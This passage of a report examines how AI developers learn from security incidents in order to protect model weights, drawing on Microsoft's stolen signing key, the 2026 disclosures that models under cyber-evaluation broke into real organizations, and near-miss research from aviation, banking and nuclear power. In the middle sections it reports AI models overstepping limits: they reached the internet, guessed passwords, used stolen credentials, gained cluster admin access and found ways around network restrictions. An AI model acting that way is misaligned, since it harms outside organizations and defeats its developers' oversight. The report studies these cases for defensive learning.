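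The state laws apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. A company that only runs other developers' models has no duty under them, even if an intruder reaches the weights on its machines. A developer can also decline to sign the EU code. These rules mainly inform governments, and a developer will rarely learn from them how a rival lost its weights.

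### A public investigator

Woods and colleagues suggested that governments could pay for investigations, as the United States does for transport accidents. The US already had something similar in the Cyber Safety Review Board, where officials and private experts examined major security incidents and published their findings. It had no power to demand evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

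The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, partway through the board's review of Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. The board's status has been uncertain since, so developers cannot count on it to explain the next major breach.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's most useful work for protecting weights is probably its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which examined how a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read other people's email. The board interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft and its main competitors in cloud computing. Like model weights, the key was a compact, extremely valuable secret. Nobody has established how the hackers got it.

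When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail servers accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the board linked to China, used the key to enter mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

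A developer could reconstruct the attacker's path, restate it without Microsoft's product names, ask whether each stage could succeed in its own systems, and test the answers. It could then give each repair an owner and a deadline, and check that the repair works.

### Reconstructing the path

A reconstruction should separate what investigators established from what they only suspect. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a networking company, before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login. Between April and August 2021, the group captured one of the engineer's tokens, used it to enter Microsoft's network and looked for documents about how Microsoft manages identities.

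By May 2023 the group had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016, but Microsoft had no records showing how or when the key left its systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the 2021 intrusion was connected, but thinks it probably was, largely because it knows of no other intrusion by this group.

The final stages are much clearer. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but it still replaced consumer account keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only on consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too.

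State Department analysts, rather than Microsoft, noticed the breach in mid-June 2023, because they had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to discover that the attackers were making their own tokens. Meanwhile, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, an effort that turned out to be useless.

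Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, ranging from an insider who took it when it was created to an attacker with a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had most probably escaped in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had never found a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. When the board asked about its plans to correct the announcement, the company replied that describing them would reveal legally privileged information.

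A company that had read only the September announcement might have done no more than clean up its crash dumps. The board considered the loss of a key far more serious when the victim doesn't know how it happened, because the victim then cannot tell whether the same weakness still exists. The reconstruction should therefore mark the cause as unknown and list several ways the key could have been taken.

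### Restating it for model weights

Removing the product names makes it harder to dismiss the case through the "distancing" described earlier. A developer that doesn't run an email service could easily decide that a flaw in Microsoft's email is irrelevant. But the restatement has to keep enough detail to be testable. "Attackers stole a credential" is too vague to check because it fits almost every breach.

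The table restates the main stages and suggests a test for each. The tests are illustrations and do not come from the board.

| At Microsoft | Without the product names | A test at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer from an acquired company probably arrived with a compromised device | A machine joins the network with an intruder already on it | Send a machine carrying harmless test malware through the process for new staff |
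| The key left by an unknown route | A secret leaves its store and no record explains how | Use the logs alone to list every copy of one model's weights, then search for copies that the list missed |
| The key still worked two years after its planned retirement | An old credential still opens the store | Try a sample of expired credentials |
| A consumer key opened business mailboxes | A credential for a less sensitive system opens a more sensitive one | Try an ordinary research account on the storage that holds the leading model |
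| A customer noticed first | The owner's own monitoring misses the theft | Copy a decoy file as large as the weights to an outside server that the developer controls, and see who reacts |

The developer next asks whether each stage of the attack could succeed in its own systems. The answer can be yes, no or unknown, and anyone who answers no should be able to name the control that would stop the attacker.

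A developer can benefit without fixing everything at once. Suppose an attack needs four stages and each has a 60% chance of success. The whole attack then has a 13% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Reducing just one stage to 10% lowers the total to about 2%. The board similarly said that the stolen signing key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, and that no government department would have lost email without the flaw in token checking.

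The calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that the attacker has no other route. Neither assumption is very safe, because a company that neglects one control may well neglect others, and a blocked attacker can look for another way in. The developer can start with the stage that is cheapest to block, but should then add other protections.

### Testing, repairing and checking

Asking staff whether an attack could succeed mostly reveals how they think the system works. Microsoft had designed separate keys for consumer and business accounts, so an engineer there could honestly have said that a consumer key would not open a government mailbox. The company did not know about the flaw that allowed this, and someone would have had to try a consumer key on a business account to find it.

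Tests also help with the unexplained stage of the attack, because a developer can check several possible explanations without knowing which was true. The crash dump theory is worth testing even though Microsoft never confirmed it. A machine that runs a model holds weights in its memory, so a crash could save part of them to a less protected disk. Staff could force a crash on a test machine and find out where the resulting file goes and who can open it.

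Each failed test needs a repair, with one named person responsible and a due date. Microsoft, for example, had automated the replacement of keys for business accounts and meant to do the same for consumer accounts. It had not done so by the time of the attack, when the signing key was two years past its planned retirement date. An automatic alarm on overdue repairs would make such delays visible, and someone senior has to decide what happens when a repair competes with work on a new product. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider giving security priority over new features until they had made substantial security improvements.

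The last step is to repeat the failed test after the repair, preferably with a tester who didn't make the repair. The developer should also rerun the test when it moves its weights, changes its cloud provider or replaces the software that controls access, because a repair made on the old system may be missing from the new one.

Microsoft had unusually good evidence that one of its repairs had worked. After it cancelled the stolen key, it saw the attackers try and fail to make new tokens, then start sending phishing emails to the people whose mailboxes they had lost access to. Microsoft no longer used the key, so it could treat any further use as hostile and trace the attackers more easily. A developer that closed the opening after a theft of weights would get no such confirmation, because the thieves would have no need to return for something they already had.

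Microsoft could not verify that it had closed the route by which the key was stolen. It assigned teams to each hypothesis and told them to show how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that the company would now detect it. That work was still going on nine months later. The repairs Microsoft made after the theft also did not prevent a different breach. In January 2024 it disclosed that another group, which the US government links to Russian intelligence, had entered its corporate email.

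Better records might have filled the gap. The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years, and suggested ten years or more for some valuable logs. Developers have good reason to do the same for weights, since an intruder may go unnoticed for years.

Some of Microsoft's competitors had drawn similar lessons from an earlier attack. In 2009, Operation Aurora struck Google and more than twenty other companies, and investigators later connected the group behind it to Storm-0558. Google rebuilt its identity system to record, where possible, every token it issues, so a forged token has no matching record. Amazon and Oracle also use designs that resist forged tokens. The board found that all the other major cloud companies had worked on the threat that Aurora exposed, but that Microsoft had not done enough.

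Google learned this first-hand, but the wider response suggests that companies can learn from attacks on their industry without each losing a signing key. The evidence comes largely from interviews with Microsoft's competitors, who had reason to present their own security favourably. But they described specific designs that customers and specialists can examine, which is more convincing than just saying they took the threat seriously.

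### From one breach to a list of routes

If a developer works from individual breaches, its protection depends on which victims happened to publish. The developer may examine signing keys thoroughly and never consider a bribed technician. The SL3 list that RAND published in August 2026 starts instead from 31 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker might reach the weights, and sets 262 security controls against them. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so many security staff will already know their form.

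A developer can record whether each control is in place, partly in place or missing, then assign owners and dates as it would after a breach of its own. A developer starting from nothing would have to complete between 22 and 44 controls a month to finish all 262 within RAND's target of six to twelve months, but most developers will already have some of them. RAND intended companies to introduce the controls gradually, so a developer can begin with those that block the most attack routes.

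When a new account of a breach appears, the developer can also look for the route it describes on the list, retest the controls that should block that route, and add the route if it is missing. Lessons can also reach the list indirectly. The board asked NIST to update Special Publication 800-53 to reflect the signing-key theft, and any list based on an updated version could pass those changes to developers who had never read about the case.

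A developer will spend money according to the list, so it matters how closely the list reflects real attacks. It appears to be based on RAND's 2024 study, which combined recorded attacks with expert testimony. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, explains that the study estimated how feasible each route was for each type of attacker. Recorded incidents can show that a route exists, but they seldom show how hard it would be to use against weights. RAND therefore relied on expert judgement as well as past cases when it described the 31 routes in the SL3 list as "high-feasibility".

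That judgement is probably most reliable for the criminals and insiders whom SL3 should stop, since more of their attacks become public. Storm-0558 was more capable than the attackers SL3 is meant to handle, yet it benefited from basic failures such as an old key that nobody had revoked. Controls designed for lesser attackers can still make a state's work harder. When a new account describes someone using a route, a developer should rate that route as more feasible than before, especially if the experts had considered it too difficult.

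## What have AI developers learned from one another's incidents?

AI developers have learned unevenly from one another's incidents. Other developers learned almost nothing from a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, because the company kept it private for more than a year. In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of a different incident led Anthropic to start searching its own records within two days, and Anthropic found three more incidents. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, which limits what developers can learn from them about preventing one.

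### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from the New York Times, whose sources said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

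OpenAI could learn directly from this minor breach, but its rivals had heard at most a rumour of it until the newspaper published its story. A month earlier, The Washington Times (2024) had asked developers about findings on the industry's security from the consultancy Gladstone AI. Google DeepMind replied in general terms, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

Even the eventual account left out most of what another company could use. It described what the hacker took, but not how the hacker got in, which control failed or who noticed. A rival could reasonably conclude that its own chat system held secrets worth stealing, but it could not check for the same weakness. OpenAI's executives seem to have considered the harm to customers and to national security, which is a different question from whether the same method would work on a rival's systems.

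### Five disclosures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had gained access to real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers switch off some of the usual safeguards to see what the model can do.

The table shows what prompted each developer to look for the problem. Only a search prompted by a peer's disclosure counts as vicarious learning.

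| Made public | Developer and case | What prompted the search | Vicarious learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI: models broke into Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | No |
| 30 July | Anthropic: models breached three organizations | OpenAI's disclosure | Yes |
| 4 August | OpenAI: models went beyond the limits of two partners' tests | Both partners told OpenAI | No |
| 6 August | Meta: a model breached one company | Probably the testing partner | No |
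| 18 September | Google: its Gemini model breached three companies | Probably the testing partner | No |

Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the alert that revealed its models' involvement came on 19 July. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the models had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's findings helped OpenAI recognize what its own investigators had found, although the announcement did not start OpenAI's search.

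Anthropic's search of its own test runs is the clearest case of a developer learning from another's incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the search began on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure and covered 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. Before the search, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed the incidents, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July.

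The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure to look for any sign that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been offline, and could then search all its records for that. The evidence for why Anthropic searched is its own statement, but the dates are consistent with it.

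Anthropic notified its testing partner, the security firm Irregular, on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during Irregular's tests, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI therefore probably learned of this second case because it had published the first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported further cases to OpenAI on 3 August.

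Meta's case became public when a journalist, Mann, reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed people who said the model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed an error in Irregular's set-up. It would not tell NPR (2026) more about what the model had done, so other developers got more detail from Mann than from Meta.

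Google's three incidents happened in May, and the company confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular said it had told all the relevant developers in late July. That makes Irregular the most likely source of the information for both Meta and Google, though either company might already have known about the incidents.

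ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, but by then it had guessed its way into one of them and used other people's login details to enter protected systems. Google's silence probably did little harm to other developers, since three of them had already published accounts of the same problem. If Google had been the first to discover it, staying silent could have left them all unaware.

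### One testing partner, four developers

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same problem. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web address, and the models had internet access by mistake. In a small fraction of runs, models attacked the real company.

Like the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, this counts as one event in an estimate of risk, but it affected four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. A careful search by one developer revealed the problem to the rest.

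*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Irregular privately notified the four developers within days, whereas the public disclosures were spread over seven weeks. The four developers needed only the private notice, but smaller developers and other testing companies had to rely on what was published.

The published accounts also differ on how widespread the problem was. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, all with unintended internet access. A company that relied on Irregular's account might check only whether its fictional names match real ones, but Anthropic's account gives it reason to check the internet access of every test. The cause is also somewhat unclear. Anthropic wrote of a misunderstanding with its partner, and a source told Sabin that Irregular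 and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

AISI's case had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, but it had not told them clearly how they could use that access. OpenAI dates the start of this test to 25 July, four days after its own disclosure about Hugging Face and two days after Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests. On 28 July, monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving a test system, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Monitoring limited the damage, but the earlier incidents had not led AISI to prevent this one.

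ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and security professionals, warned against treating the summer's cases as repeats of the same escape. Turning off internet access by default would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where models without direct internet access found a way around the restriction.

AISI also published a more useful account than Irregular did. AISI named the models, counted the incidents and reported when staff detected them. The Record criticized Irregular for providing nothing comparable. Irregular concluded that companies should agree in advance on how to share evidence, such as records of what a model did. Anthropic had to withhold most of its records to protect the victims, so other developers could not examine them for signs that its summary left out.

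Some changes followed quickly. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests, and Anthropic planned stricter checks on its suppliers. These are mostly the companies' own descriptions of their plans, so it is too early to say how well the changes will work.

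Publishing a lesson does not ensure that others apply it, as events in October show. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) probed the research organization's site and impersonated its staff. The agents were taking part in a test involving another outside company, Trajectory Labs, and reached no private data. Trajectory Labs may have read every account from the summer and still made a different mistake.

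### What carries over to weights

In all these cases, developers' own models harmed other organizations. A thief seeking a developer's weights would instead attack the developer, and with a different goal. Some of the lessons still apply, because both kinds of attacker rely on weak passwords, open connections and inattentive defenders.

OpenAI's response produced the most direct lesson about weights, which is that a developer has to know where every copy is to protect them from thieves. To stop the research model mainly responsible for the attack and related models from running, OpenAI moved their weights to restricted storage and deleted copies elsewhere. It reported this work as complete by 23 July, but on 29 July, during a company-wide emergency, it found another saved version from the same family.

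Securing credentials is probably the easiest first step. Several of the models got in by guessing passwords or using login details left in public. A thief can look in the same places, so a developer should search public code and datasets for its own credentials and cancel any it finds.

The cases also give developers a reason to test network restrictions instead of trusting them. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly thought the test machines were offline, and a developer may be equally mistaken about the machines that hold its weights. OpenAI now lets its research systems make outgoing connections only to approved destinations and is adding alarms for unusual volumes of outgoing data. Such alarms could catch someone copying terabytes of weights, though they are of little use against the theft of a password, which is only a few characters long.

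The lessons about monitoring apply only partly to model weights. Irregular found that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. They were hard to spot because the records of a hacking test are full of attacks. Developers have a milder version of this problem with weights, since a useful alarm has to distinguish theft from the legitimate copies that staff and software make whenever a model moves to new machines.

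OpenAI's most promising improvement is its expansion of software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company calculated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The software would help much less against a human thief, who leaves no such record of their thinking. Better training of the models, which both OpenAI and Anthropic plan, would not stop a human intruder either.

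Some suppliers can also reach models directly. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal systems to assess its safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access can include saved versions of models. METR is also due to work inside Anthropic, so its staff could notice a weakness that both companies share. But every organization with access to weights gives thieves another possible route to them, and attackers had already probed METR's public systems in May.

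The incidents reveal little about how well developers guard their best models. Anthropic ran its tests on separate machines with no access to sensitive internal systems, so the models' behaviour did not test the protection around its weights. OpenAI's models gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which is much closer to the access a thief would need. But they were trying to pass a test rather than take the company's weights, and they caused enough disruption to set off alarms. A state intelligence agency, by contrast, could bribe an employee, wait for months and avoid attracting attention.

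The damage was also easier to repair than a theft of weights would be, because the victims could replace stolen credentials, change weak passwords and rebuild the affected systems.

### Why developers share evidence on distillation

Developers have cooperated more openly against distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum. The joint warning that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued in September could also reach companies outside the Forum.

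This kind of evidence is relatively easy to share. A developer that finds a rival's researchers among its customers can report the deception without having to admit that an intruder got into its servers. The same rival may be using several developers' models, so each benefits from learning which payment methods, addresses or patterns of questions to look for. The main victims also agree about who the opponents are. By contrast, a developer whose weights were stolen might have to reveal its own mistakes to competitors without knowing who the thief was.

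A distillation campaign also gives a developer many chances to notice it. Suppose a rival uses 500 fraudulent accounts and the developer has an independent 1% chance of recognizing each one. The developer then has a better than 99% chance of recognizing at least one, compared with a 1% chance of noticing a single theft of weights that is as hard to detect as one account. Once it recognizes a fraudulent account, it can look for others that share the same payment details.

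The developer can also learn from its own response. Closing the rival's accounts keeps the rival from collecting more answers, and the developer can then watch whether it returns with new accounts and different questions. From each new attempt, the developer can learn whether its last defence worked, which it can't learn from a single theft of weights.

Limits on network speed could make stealing weights a little more like distillation, because a slow theft gives the developer repeated chances to stop it while the loss is only partial. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but about 23 days at one megabyte per second. If the developer has a 10% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, it has about a 91% chance of noticing before the slower copy is complete. These numbers are illustrative, and a speed limit would not stop an employee from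 carrying the weights out on a disk.

### The public record of weight theft

As of November 2026, no leading developer has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The closest cases involve either models the developer had already given to outsiders or secrets other than weights.

In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. Both leaks, which RAND cited, came through people with legitimate access, so stronger defences against intruders would not have prevented them. Reports of the Fireworks breaches did not identify the models involved.

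Employees have also taken or been accused of leaking other secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train its models. He had uploaded confidential files to a personal account over about a year. Later in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of revealing the internal designs of its models to an outside researcher. The three dispute the company's account, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

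The lack of a confirmed weight theft is only modestly reassuring. At least two of the victims of Anthropic's models had missed intrusions that used basic methods, though none of the victims was an AI developer with a large security team. A skilled thief would take more care to stay hidden. Developers may also know of more incidents than they publish. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If that allegation is accurate, other developers have seen detailed accounts of only a small share of those incidents.

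A developer that discovered a theft of its weights could have the same reasons to stay silent as OpenAI's executives did in 2023, because a thief can copy a model without exposing any customer's data.

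## Do near misses teach caution or complacency?

A developer can also learn from near misses in its own systems, which do it little or no harm. People tend to be reassured by a near miss unless something shows them how close the harm came. The aviation and nuclear power industries built institutions to make sure people learn from near misses, and AI developers could copy parts of those institutions. Security has an extra difficulty, because the attacker may learn from the near miss too.

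### Why one event supports two conclusions

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer types the wrong destination into a routine job, which starts copying a leading model's weights to publicly readable storage. A rule on outgoing traffic blocks the transfer before any file leaves. One manager concludes that the defences work, while another concludes that a typing mistake almost made the weights public.

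Both reactions to the blocked transfer are partly justified. The yearly risk of a loss depends on how often dangerous transfers reach the last control and how likely that control is to fail. The blocked transfer suggests that dangerous transfers reach the control more often than previously thought, but also that the control is less likely to fail.

A small extension of the earlier risk model shows which matters more. In this illustration, the developer's starting beliefs are weighted as if it had already seen half a dangerous transfer in five years, and one success and one failure by the control. The table shows the developer's estimates before and after one more year.

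| What happened during the year | Dangerous transfers per year | Chance that the control fails | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.10 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0.08 | 50% | 0.04 |
| The control blocked one transfer | 0.25 | 33% | 0.08 |
| The control missed one transfer, which failed by luck | 0.25 | 67% | 0.17 |

The blocked transfer gives the developer more confidence in its control, but the estimated risk still rises because such transfers now look more common. If the control missed the transfer and the copy failed only because the outside storage was full, the estimate more than triples, assuming no such luck next time. The developer lost nothing in any of these cases, so a company that records only losses would count each as an uneventful year.

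The comforting conclusion is sometimes correct. If a developer already knew of a dozen such transfers a year, it would learn little about how often they happen from one more, and the block would mostly be evidence that the control works.

### What people conclude without help

In experiments, people tend towards complacency after near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. They first asked people to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had skipped investigating a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed, and others that the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way. Participants rated the manager nearly as highly after the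 near miss as after the success, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

A second experiment tested whether this feeling changes behaviour. Participants decided each day how to run a simulated Mars rover, knowing that driving in bad weather could damage its wheels. The students among them received payoffs. All participants saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. The paragraph had made the risk feel lower, although the risk they could calculate was the same.

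*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same effect in decisions about flood insurance. People who had information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy it.

Near misses can make people more cautious or more complacent, depending on how they interpret them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about storms involving a household, a cruise and an oil rig, using participants with varying amounts of real experience with such hazards. Participants who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. Schneier (2015) recommended the research to readers of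 his security blog in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

The same near miss can seem reassuring or alarming, depending on how it is described. A house sounds sturdy if we hear that it came through a hurricane undamaged, but dangerous if we hear that a tree landed where the children usually sleep in summer, even though nobody was hurt. Dillon-Merrill, in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. She believes they change how bad people expect the consequences to be, rather than how likely they think the event is. If so, a security chief who reports only that the chance of theft has doubled may get less response than one who also explains what the company would have lost.

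Most of these decisions were about imaginary situations, and real behaviour may be less easily swayed. Dillon-Merrill describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran arrived later that year. She also notes that researchers don't yet know whose view prevails when people who disagree make a decision together. This is the usual situation in a company, where a security team that saw a control barely work has to persuade executives who heard only that it worked.

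The rover experiment also differs from a developer's situation because participants received failure data at the start, so they had little reason to revise their estimate of the risk after a lucky escape. Nobody can give a developer the true failure rate of its controls, so it has to learn something about that rate from near misses. It would be a mistake to note only that no breach occurred and ignore how close one came.

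### Which near misses led to improvement

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to study US commercial airlines. Airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious harm.

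Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes two conditions for airlines to learn from near misses. The near miss had to fit a category that the airline already recognized, and people had to know that events in that category had caused accidents before. The second condition is hard for AI developers to meet because no disaster involving the weights of a closed model has been publicly confirmed. Developers can partly make up for this by linking each near miss to a real breach elsewhere that used the same route, such as the theft of Microsoft's signing key.

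The article also describes how a dangerous habit can come to seem normal. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landed too fast on a short runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Its pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before. Investigators concluded that the same landing on a longer runway would probably not have ended in an accident. Pilots could have treated each earlier landing as a warning, but those landings had seemed to show that the approach was safe.

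A count of near misses can be interpreted in more than one way. Georgetown University also gives a month of surveillance data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways that month, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. The last column below is calculated from Georgetown's figures.

| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
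|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York (Kennedy) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most close calls and Memphis the fewest, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. The article claims that close calls were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by its own counts Atlanta's rate was about 11% lower. Even a correct rate is ambiguous, because an airport with many close calls may be dangerous or may have controllers who are good at handling aircraft close together. A developer whose control blocks twenty transfers of weights in a month has the same problem. The developer needs to know how many transfers took place in total and how many the control would have missed.

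Kim and Miner had found that banks benefited from seeing others nearly fail. *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) examined what banks learned from their own recoveries. It followed 2,696 US banks founded between 1984 and 1998, of which 259 failed. A bank counted as having recovered if its financial rating fell to a level that signalled a high risk of failure, stayed there for at least two quarters and then rose again.

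A little recovery experience made banks more likely to fail, and further experience began to reduce that risk only above a threshold. Kim and colleagues counted each recovery as 1 divided by its age in quarters and added up the results, so a recovery from the previous quarter counted as 1 and one from a year earlier as 0.25. The threshold was a score of 1.00, but the average score was 0.10, so most banks never had enough recent recoveries to reach it.

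Above the threshold, further recoveries lower a bank's risk of failure, but the bank can still be more likely to fail than one that never got into trouble. For a bank with no record of strong performance, the published estimates imply that this is the case at every level of recovery experience in the data. Some of the extra risk may reflect lasting weaknesses that caused the trouble in the first place. Periods of strong performance made recoveries more useful, and an average amount of strong performance lowered the threshold to 0.63.

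Kim and colleagues attribute the early harm to what they call superstitious learning. Managers credit whatever they did just before the recovery and repeat it when the next problem arrives, whether or not it helped. Kim and colleagues did not observe this behavior in the banks they measured, so the explanation is less certain than the pattern. An AI developer that stops one intruder by cancelling a password could make the same mistake if it then relies on cancelling passwords to stop every intrusion.

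Leaders can affect which near misses an organization notices. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA recognized near misses more readily when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. Employees paid attention to what managers backed with action.

Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a good reason to look for near misses, but it does not mean that most of them lead to disasters. Investigators search for earlier warnings after a disaster, but nobody makes a comparable search when nothing happens.

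### A mountain near Washington

Even when people interpret a near miss correctly, the warning may not reach the organization that needs it. On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA flight 514 to approach Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather, while the aircraft was still far from the runway. The pilots thought this meant they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude their chart gave for the last part of the approach. The controller expected them to stay high enough to clear the ground in between. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

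About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started encouraging crews to report such events, and this crew did. The company learned from the near miss and warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way.

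A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and can phone the reporter with questions. They then return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, remove other identifying details from the account and add it to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

Limited immunity also gives pilots a personal reason to report. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or people with a recent violation on record.

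NASA has received more than two million reports, strong evidence that people trust the system. It's much harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented. The FAA also required airliners to carry instruments that warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground, which alone would have made a repeat of the TWA crash less likely.

### A valve in Ohio

The nuclear industry had a similar warning, and this time people who understood it tried to pass it on. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. The operators judged from their instruments that the system had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency supply. After about twenty minutes they realized what had happened and closed a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

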